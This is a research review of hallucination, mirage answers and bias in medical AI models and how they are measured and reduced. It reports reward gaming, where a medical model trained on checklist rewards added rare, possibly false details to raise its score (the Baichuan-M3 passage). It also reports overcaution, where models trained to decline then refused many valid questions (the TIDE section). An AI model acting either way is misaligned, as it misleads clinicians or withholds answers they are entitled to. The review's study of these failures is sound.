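MedXpertQA-MM offers five choices, so random guessing would score about 20%. The models scored 39–52% on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images, which is good evidence that they used the images. On MicroVQA, their scores were close to guessing. Both results underrate the models, because deleting the questions that any model had answered correctly without images also removed easy questions and lucky guesses. The scores are useful for comparing these three models, but they do not measure how well any of them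 interprets images.

Hospitals can easily guard against missing images with software that blocks any question sent without a readable, non-blank image. The software can also check that the patient identifier in the image file matches the record. These checks establish that the right image reached the model, but not that the model's answer depends on it.

### Erasing only the finding

Removing an entire image cannot show whether an answer about a polyp depends on the polyp, because it removes everything else too. In a November 2026 study, Gurram and colleagues erased only the lesion from each of 219 colonoscopy, X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT images, using an editing program to fill the area to match its surroundings. As a control, they used the same program to fill a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The models received the same yes-or-no question about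 every version of an image.

The study's main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is calculated as:

gap = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

An image counts as "denied" if the model answers that the finding is absent or declines to decide. A perfect reader would score 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers "no" whenever it detects editing. In the table, "lesion-free" images are unedited images without a marked lesion. MedScope-4B is a small model that the researchers trained on edited images.

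| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Reports an erased lesion | Reports a lesion on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
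| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The nine commercial models were almost equally accurate when the lesion was present, but they differed by about 20 percentage points when it had been erased. When the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, none of the models reported a finding, and all returned a request for a better image. Their instructions had offered that option, whereas Phantom-0 included no such prompt, so this difference may partly explain the improvement over the earlier 60%.

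Erasing a lesion can leave some of it behind, which is one reason the rates for erased lesions are not clinical error rates. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed a sample without knowing which images the researchers had edited. They judged that the finding was still present in 16 of 36 erased images. On the other 20, the commercial models reported it 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). This is the study's strongest evidence that the models report findings that are absent, but it rests on only 20 images and interim results.

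The wording of the question also affected the results. The commercial models reported 26.9% of erased polyps when asked about a polyp, and 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. Some answers to the broader question could be correct, because another abnormality might remain in the image.

Models make similar errors outside medicine. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on pictures edited to remove an essential part of an object. On average, the models recognised that the part was not visible in only 50.6% of the edited pictures, though each answered at least 94.2% of the originals correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 70.1%, though it did worst of the commercial models on erased lesions. A good result on everyday pictures therefore does not reliably predict how a model will handle medical ones.

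Changing the prompt can reduce the problem. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers masked the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, for a diagnosis. The model gave a diagnosis for 88% of the images, defaulting to a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked for a description before the diagnosis, the model declined to diagnose 72% of the time.

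### Why training leaves room for these errors

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training penalty. If 95% of the training questions about a collapsed lung have the answer "no", a model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or about 0.20. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69. Learning the usual answer therefore removes most of the penalty, and reading the image perfectly could remove only the remaining 0.20.

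In general, the most that the image can save is:

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. *H* measures the uncertainty about the answer given the question alone, or given both the question and the image. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, training does little to teach a model to use the image.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the penalty does not determine how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model acts as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. If they are right, the lean towards serious disease could arise because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

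In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behaviour in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present. In the main comparison, the probe was right 57–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe that compared two answers about the same image reached 71–97%, but a clinician normally has only one answer.

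Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from the wording of the question and others from a false internal picture. If so, removing clues from the wording would prevent only some of them. Their labels are not enough to establish this, because a model may also give the same answer twice when the image confirms its guess. The researchers leave open whether the internal signal causes the behaviour.

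In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (October 2026), Hao and Floresca used probes to study when a model abstains. They tested MedGemma on images that they gradually blurred or covered with noise, using only cases that the model had first answered confidently and correctly. They then found the level of damage at which its share of confident, correct answers fell to what always giving the same answer would achieve. At that level, MedGemma still chose an answer over "I don't know" in 16–100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

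The probes separated answering from abstaining with scores of 0.895 to 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, they predicted whether MedGemma would answer, not whether it had enough evidence to answer. Hao and Floresca count any answer at the critical level as a mirage, even a correct one, so their rates are not comparable with those from Phantom-0.

### Training models to decline

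Ahmed and colleagues tested a remedy called TIDE. They first took the part of the model that connects images to language and trained it to match questions with the right images. They then showed the model each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and one from an unrelated field. The model learned to answer when shown the right image and to decline when shown any of the others.

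Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, it fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from unrelated fields. On wrong images of the same kind, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. The true rates are probably all lower, because human reviewers accepted only about 60% of the mirages that the automatic judge flagged in a sample.

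This result depended on the wrong images. In a smaller set of tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate at 77.3%.

TIDE also made the models refuse more questions that they should have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

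When an image is of the right type but belongs to the wrong patient, checking the patient identifier is a better safeguard than relying on the model's judgement. For example, if the question is whether a patient has a collapsed lung, another patient's chest X-ray appears to contain everything needed to answer it.

*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and checks whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. Withholding the least certain 30% of queries removed more than half of the remaining mirages. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best detectors could match TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but with lower accuracy on valid images. Unlike training, a detector can only discard an answer, not improve it.

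Results for MedScope-4B suggest that such training may not transfer well to ordinary images. Gurram and colleagues tested the model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Each pair came from one video, with a polyp visible in only one frame. Despite its low error rate on erased lesions, MedScope-4B did no better than the model it was built from. A later version that was also trained on unedited images did better on pairs from a new hospital, where it beat two of three commercial models.

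### Recognition, recall and reasoning

A wrong answer about a medical image can come from faulty knowledge or reasoning as well as from misreading the image. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 7,031 medical image questions to separate these three sources of error. Each model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. To keep earlier mistakes from affecting the step being tested, the researchers replaced the earlier steps with reference text. For example, they gave the model a reference description of the image before checking its medical knowledge.

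In tests of 11 models in June 2026, recognition errors, which are errors in describing the image, were usually the most common. Across the four source datasets, Gemini 3 Flash made recognition errors on an average of 25.8% of questions, recall errors on 4.0% and reasoning errors on 2.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the oldest Qwen model tested, had rates of 65.9%, 45.5% and 18.1% for the same three error types.

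Which correction helped more depended on the questions. On VQA-RAD, supplying the reference description raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 percentage points, while supplying the reference knowledge raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, which asks harder clinical questions, the description raised accuracy by 13.8 points and the knowledge by 33.4. Better image reading alone would therefore leave many MedXpertQA errors uncorrected.

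These figures make the separation look more reliable than it is. Another AI model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the reference text, and an automatic filter checked only that the text was complete and supported the correct answer. A reference description could therefore be wrong about the image, or reveal the answer to the model being tested. Two people with medical backgrounds checked a tenth of the benchmark and agreed with the automatic judge on about 90–92% of the error labels.

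A correct answer is weak evidence that a model read the image correctly. Qwen3-VL-Plus answered 67.2% of the questions correctly but made recognition errors on 47.2%. Because those shares total more than 100%, at least 14% of its answers must have been correct despite an error in the description. In a radiology report, the next doctor may rely on that description.

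## Invented facts in language-model answers and notes

A language model can invent facts even when no image is involved. A doctor who asks about a drug, a guideline or a patient's history may get a false answer written as fluently as a true one.

### How likely text becomes a false statement

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a doctor asks for the half-life of a rarely used drug. In the training text, a number of hours nearly always follows "the half-life is about", so the model has learned the form of the answer. If the training text hardly ever gave this drug's half-life, the model might assign 30% to "6", 25% to "8", 20% to "12" and the rest to other numbers. Whichever number it picks, the sentence will be grammatical and specific. The model may then recommend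 a dosing interval based on the invented number, because that number is now part of the text it is continuing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to the goal of the first stage of training, which is to match the overall distribution of text. They prove that this goal leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. They argue that writing one word at a time is not the root of the problem, since people also speak one word at a time.

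The proof compares writing with the task of telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

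rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of true statements, which is usually tiny compared with *E*. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up. Training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down.

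The factor of 2 applies both when the model accepts falsehoods and when it rejects true statements. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes any falsehood it accepts with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as much. If the model rejects true statements that make up 10% of real text, those statements make up 5% of the test. When δ is near zero, the model must then put about 10% of its probability on statements it rejects. Nearly all of those are false, so about 10% of its output will be false.

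A model can learn the patterns of spelling and classify almost perfectly, so the formula allows an error rate near zero. Birthdays have no pattern to learn. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

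References to medical papers are similarly arbitrary, and the results of *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* fit this account. Researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for literature reviews on three mental disorders, and it fabricated 35 of its 176 citations (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar topics. Among the fabricated citations that came with a digital identifier, 64% had one that worked but led to an unrelated article, so a doctor who checked only that the link opened would miss most of them.

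*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise returned "I don't know". The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues accept as valid. A clinical tool needs to be able to decline questions it can't answer reliably.

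### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers tune a model after its first stage of training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by declining. If an error loses one point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so declining scores higher.

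In general, if an error costs *c* points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*):

| Cost of an error | Guessing pays above | Average score for a guess with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. They want to change the popular benchmarks rather than add more hallucination tests, because developers compete on the popular ones.

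Even a medical test designed to measure hallucination can reward guessing. Med-HALT, which Kim and colleagues used, gives one point for a correct answer and deducts 0.25 for an incorrect one. A random guess among four options therefore earns 0.25 − 0.1875, or about 0.06 points on average. Kim and colleagues' printed formula deducts 0.25 for any response that does not match the correct answer, so "I don't know" would score worse than a random guess.

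The people and programs that grade answers during tuning add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model tuned on their ratings learns to give confident answers even when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, but less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises answering and receives a score for each attempt.

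*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a similar problem with using detailed checklists to train a medical model. An earlier version of the model learned mainly from a list of clauses that an AI judge marked as satisfied or not. Satisfied clauses added or subtracted points, and a formula rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. For example, if the clauses are worth 6, 3 and −5, an answer that satisfies only the first scores (6 + 5)/14, or 0.79. Adding a detail that satisfies the second raises the score to 1, even if the detail is false, as long as no clause penalises it. Once the earlier model had satisfied the common clauses, it began adding rarer clinical details to raise its score slightly, which increased the risk of hallucination. For the new version, the developers added a reward based on checking individual claims against medical sources.

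These arguments show what the scores reward, but not how many false answers the scoring causes. Better evidence would be a finding that models can avoid inventing facts but do so only when asked.

### Details planted in the question

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases and had physicians check them. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They gave the cases to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the fabricated detail.

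Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations cut the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next piece of text, gave no significant improvement. That makes sense if the invention is itself the most probable continuation, since a question about a named disease is usually followed by text that describes the disease.

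The fall from 66% to 44% suggests that models could often have flagged the invented detail but did not do so by default. But every case contained a fabrication, so the experiment cannot show how often the warning would lead a model to reject a genuine but rare test, which a doctor who works with rare diseases would also need to know.

The 66% also does not measure how often ordinary answers contain an invented fact. Doctors seldom ask about tests that do not exist, although typing errors, copied notes and faulty transcripts can put a false detail into a question. A closely related problem is a model going along with a doctor's mistaken belief, but in that case the doctor has a view for the model to agree with.

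*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a single warning prompt, the rates fell to 7.67% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4o. Respan, a software vendor, took GPT-5's higher unwarned rate as a sign that hallucination "did not scale away". However, GPT-5's lower rate when warned is consistent with a weakness in its default behaviour more than in its ability to recognise a fabrication.

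GPT-5 did somewhat worse than GPT-4o in the default result, but much better in OpenAI's own figures. ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* gives hallucination rates on medical questions of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5. A hospital that relied on the 1.6% figure would not know how GPT-5 responds when a question contains a false detail.

The GPT-5 study also tested for demographic bias. The researchers presented each of 500 emergency cases once with each of 32 sociodemographic labels and once with no label. For each version, GPT-5 judged how urgent the case was, whether the patient needed more tests, what level of treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. Because the clinical details stayed the same, any consistent difference in its answers had to come from the label.

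GPT-5's answers varied by label at least as much as GPT-4o's. It assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several historically marginalised groups. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended a mental health assessment in 100% of cases, whereas GPT-4o did so in 41–73% for comparable groups. A rate of 100% means the recommendation did not depend on the case, so a patient with a broken wrist would get the same recommendation as a patient with severe depression who shared the label.

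### Why general models beat medical ones

Kim and colleagues compared 11 models on tests that included Med-HALT and found that models trained on medical text hallucinated more than general models. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones.

Med-HALT tests two different abilities, reasoning and memory. The reasoning tests include nonsensical questions that a model should reject and multiple-choice questions with no correct option. The memory tests include tasks such as giving a paper's title from its number in PubMed, a database of medical research. A model may therefore score badly because it answers meaningless questions, which is a serious problem in patient care, or because it cannot recall index numbers, which hardly matters there.

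*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* attributes the gap to calibration, arguing that broader training makes general models better at recognizing when they are uncertain. It also reports that medical models scored 88.7% on ordinary accuracy and general models 85.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this account, the extra medical training preserved or added knowledge but made the models less able to hold back when uncertain.

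A simpler explanation is that the general models were better to begin with. In the first version of their study, Kim and colleagues compared recent systems such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which developers had built in 2023 from much weaker general models. Comparing models of equal size removes part of this problem. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Qwen3-VL and MedGemma at 4 billion. The general model did better in both comparisons on all five types of image.

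Size therefore does not explain everything, but Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different companies and differ in much more than their medical training. A cleaner test would train a copy of one general model on medical text and compare it with the original. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that further training on new facts can at first reduce hallucinations and later increase them. This result makes it plausible that medical training can do harm, but the comparison of 11 models does not establish it.

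### Were the remaining errors failures of reasoning?

Kim and colleagues also had physicians examine the remaining errors, and concluded that 64–72% came from faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. If so, developers should focus on how models reason, since adding more medical text would help little.

Asking a model to work step by step reduced hallucinations, although the instruction added no medical facts. Where this helped, the model must already have had the knowledge it needed or been able to find it in the question.

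The choice of tasks weakens the conclusion, however. The physicians marked answers about case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret its laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The case report supplied most of the facts, so gaps in knowledge were less likely to cause errors, and nearly all errors on the ordering task had to be errors of timing. On the memory tests in Med-HALT, where a model has to recall the title of a paper, most errors would presumably come from gaps in knowledge. Such gaps also mattered in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where models did much better on hard clinical questions when given the relevant knowledge. The 64–72% therefore applies to errors on these tasks, not to language models' errors in general.

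Errors are also difficult to sort into these two groups. If a model writes that a drug caused a rash that began before the first dose, a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the model confused the dates or lacks information about how such reactions develop.

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) asked BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, and it answered 348 incorrectly. GPT-4o then labelled the errors and could give each answer more than one label. It marked 98.0% of the wrong answers as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as containing fabricated sources. At least 80% of the wrong answers must therefore have been labelled as both factual errors and incomplete reasoning.

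In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 74.1% when the question came with one discharge summary to 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Liao and colleagues conclude that most errors came from failing to combine evidence across the record. The trend fits that conclusion, though questions about several admissions may also be harder in other ways. People also found the answers hard to judge. Three medical students who checked a sample of 100 had an agreement score of only 0.287, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

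### Notes and summaries

Summarising a consultation should be easier than answering from memory, because the model is given the transcript. The most detailed early measurement of hallucination in such summaries comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a project known as CREOLA. Most of the researchers worked at Tortus, a London company that sells software for writing clinical notes. The team used language models of the time to turn consultation transcripts into 450 notes, with 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Clinicians then checked every sentence of the notes against the transcripts.

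| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences affected | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Judged major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

A major error was one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Hallucinations were much more likely to be major than omissions. But the two percentages have different denominators, because a transcript contains far more sentences than a note. Notes averaged 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions each, so major omissions were more than three times as common. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a doctor reading the finished note sees nothing to question.

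With about 29 sentences in each note, the 1.47% rate amounts to 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, or roughly two for every five notes. The rate is an average over all 18 set-ups, including poor ones that the team later improved, so it does not describe a finished product.

Other early studies also found that errors were common but mostly minor. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. Both models invented information and omitted relevant details, but the average error had a low potential for harm. A low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

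*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared a custom system's notes with those physicians wrote for colleagues taking over their patients. Raters gave the top mark for correctness to 65.3% of the generated notes and 90.7% of the physicians' notes. On a five-point scale for patient safety, the generated notes averaged 4.06 and the physicians' notes 4.50. Physicians make mistakes too, so we cannot judge from the software's results alone whether it would make the record better or worse.

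Of the 30 summarisation studies in the review that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite, only two tested the system on data from another institution and only one analysed the risk to patients.

### Speech recognition in AI scribes

An AI scribe drafts the note of a consultation, usually in two steps. One model transcribes the speech, and another writes the note from the transcript. CREOLA measured only the second step, so a note that repeats a sentence nobody spoke counts as correct if the sentence is in the transcript.

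Speech recognition systems can invent sentences for much the same reason as language models. Modern systems generate the most likely text for the sound they receive, and a long pause provides little information. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions to be harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech, so patients who speak slowly or hesitate may be at greater risk.

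These results concern the versions of Whisper available in 2023, and the recordings were not consultations. They still show that a clinician would need the original audio to catch such an error. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that one company had built a medical scribe on Whisper and deleted the recordings for data safety. Deleting them protects privacy but leaves the doctor's memory as the only check on the transcript.

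An invented phrase left in the medical record can also mislead the next system that reads it. If a transcript adds a disease the patient never mentioned, a language model that later answers questions about that patient is in the same position as the models Omar and colleagues tested.

### Using several agents instead of one

Developers increasingly split clinical work among several copies of a model, called agents, that exchange drafts or criticise one another's work. Comparing the agents' answers should remove many of the mistakes they don't share, but when they make the same mistake, their agreement will make an invented fact look better supported.

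Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, compared a single model with three such arrangements in October 2026:

- **Panel:** three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- **Debate:** three agents read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds, after which another agent writes the final answer.
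- **Hierarchical:** three agents propose answers, three more write new answers after reading them, and a final agent combines the results.

The study tested every arrangement with four models on three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Each combination was tested on 200 items. Another AI model split the written reasoning into claims and checked each one, so a correct answer could still count as containing hallucinations.

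Collaboration improved the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons with a single model. It clearly affected hallucination in only 12, decreasing it in four and increasing it in eight. All four decreases came from GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With 36 comparisons at the 95% level, chance would produce about two apparent effects, so most of the 12 are probably real.

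On the exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone and 13.1% when it worked as a panel. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a much weaker model, the rate rose from 29.7% alone to 32.6% as a panel. Increasing the panel from three specialists to seven made both models slightly worse. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the number of agents or their arrangement.

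When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash worked as a panel, claims that the reference sources contradicted fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but claims that the sources could neither confirm nor refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Jang and colleagues call the second kind fabrications. Some may be true statements that were missing from the textbooks they searched, but a doctor would still have trouble checking them.

The model that wrote the final answer had a large effect on hallucinations. When the researchers kept the earlier drafts by Qwen3-32B but had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer, contradicted claims on the exam questions fell from 9.3% to 4.3% and unverifiable ones from 16.7% to 11.2%. This fits their explanation that collaboration helps only if the model is good at revising its own text. When they pointed out each model's errors to it, every model except Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hallucinated less, and GPT-5.4-mini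 improved the most. Liao and colleagues likewise found that having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers significantly improved accuracy for only three of five open models.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, found a clearer benefit. Averaged across six models, the hallucination rate fell from 33.6% with one agent to 20.6% with several, and omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Some of the six models could still have got worse. The system was designed for a single decision, whereas Jang and colleagues used general arrangements on varied tasks. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped the agents find one another's errors. A hospital considering a multi-agent system would have to compare it with a single copy of the same model on its own task, and check the reasoning as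 well as the final answers.

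## How biased care in past records becomes biased advice

A system can give harmful advice without inventing anything. If doctors have treated two groups of patients differently, a system that learns accurately from their records will recommend different care for each group too. Bias can enter when clinicians decide whom to test and what to write down, when developers choose which outcome the system learns to predict, and when software turns a probability into a recommendation.

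### From the clinic to the training data

A disease appears in the records only if someone looks for it. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. Doctors find 80 of the cases in group A but only 50 in group B, because they test group B less. A system trained on these diagnoses will estimate a risk of 8% for group A and 5% for group B, although the true risk is 10% for both. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the error, because the test records undercount the disease in the same way.

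Gaps in care between women and men are common in emergency medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews evidence that women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, wait longer than men with equivalent symptoms and receive less thorough testing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), by the same researchers, cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

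Clinicians' wording carries bias too. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a review which found that clinicians attribute women's pain to psychological causes more often than men's. If notes describe a woman as anxious and a man with the same symptoms as in pain, deleting the patients' sex from the records does not remove that difference.

Some predictors measure contact with doctors more than illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. A model that relies on them may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

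In an early test, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the classifiers marked a sick patient as having no finding. The classifiers made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Software had extracted the diagnostic labels from radiologists' reports, so if a radiologist had also missed the disease, the classifier's miss counted as correct. The experiment showed a gap between groups, but not how much of it came from the labels.

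### How copying becomes amplification

Amplification often comes from the last step, when software converts a probability into a single recommendation.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 60% of patients in group A and 40% in group B, all with the same illness, and nothing else in the records predicts who received it. The training penalty is lowest when the model outputs 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. These probabilities are calibrated to the records and keep the gap at 20 percentage points. A rule that recommends the drug when the probability is above 0.5 widens the gap to 100 points, because it recommends the drug to everyone in group A and no one in group B. It would do the same if the records were split 51% to 49%.

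Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a measure of this change. For one treatment and two groups, it reduces to:

amplification = ½ × [(*r*_A − *p*_A) − (*r*_B − *p*_B)]

Here *p* is the share of a group that received the drug in the records, *r* is the share for whom the system recommends it, and A is the group that received it more often. The result is half the change in the gap between groups. The full measure averages over every combination of group and outcome.

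| How the system uses the probability | Group A gets the drug | Group B gets the drug | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the most common choice | 100% | 0% | +0.40 |
| Chooses at random, in proportion to the probability | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Recommends the drug above 0.3 | 100% | 100% | −0.10 |
| Recommends the drug above 0.7 | 0% | 0% | −0.10 |

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) stresses that a score of zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the labels. The measure also does not account for which treatment is right. If every patient needs the drug, a threshold of 0.3 works very well and one of 0.7 does serious harm, yet both score −0.10.

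Developers who select for accuracy will tend to choose the rule that amplifies the bias, because recommending the most common choice matches the records for 60% of patients in each group, while choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities matches them for 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Random choice also gives identical patients different treatment. A language model set to pick its most probable next piece of text follows the same kind of rule as software with a threshold of 0.5.

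Showing the clinician the calibrated probability avoids this step, but the clinician can easily reintroduce it by prescribing whenever the probability is above 50%. The probability also measures how often doctors gave the drug to similar patients, not whether this patient needs it. A display that read "doctors gave this drug to 40% of similar patients" would at least make that clear.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

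The best-known case of a biased label involves software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th.

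The score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

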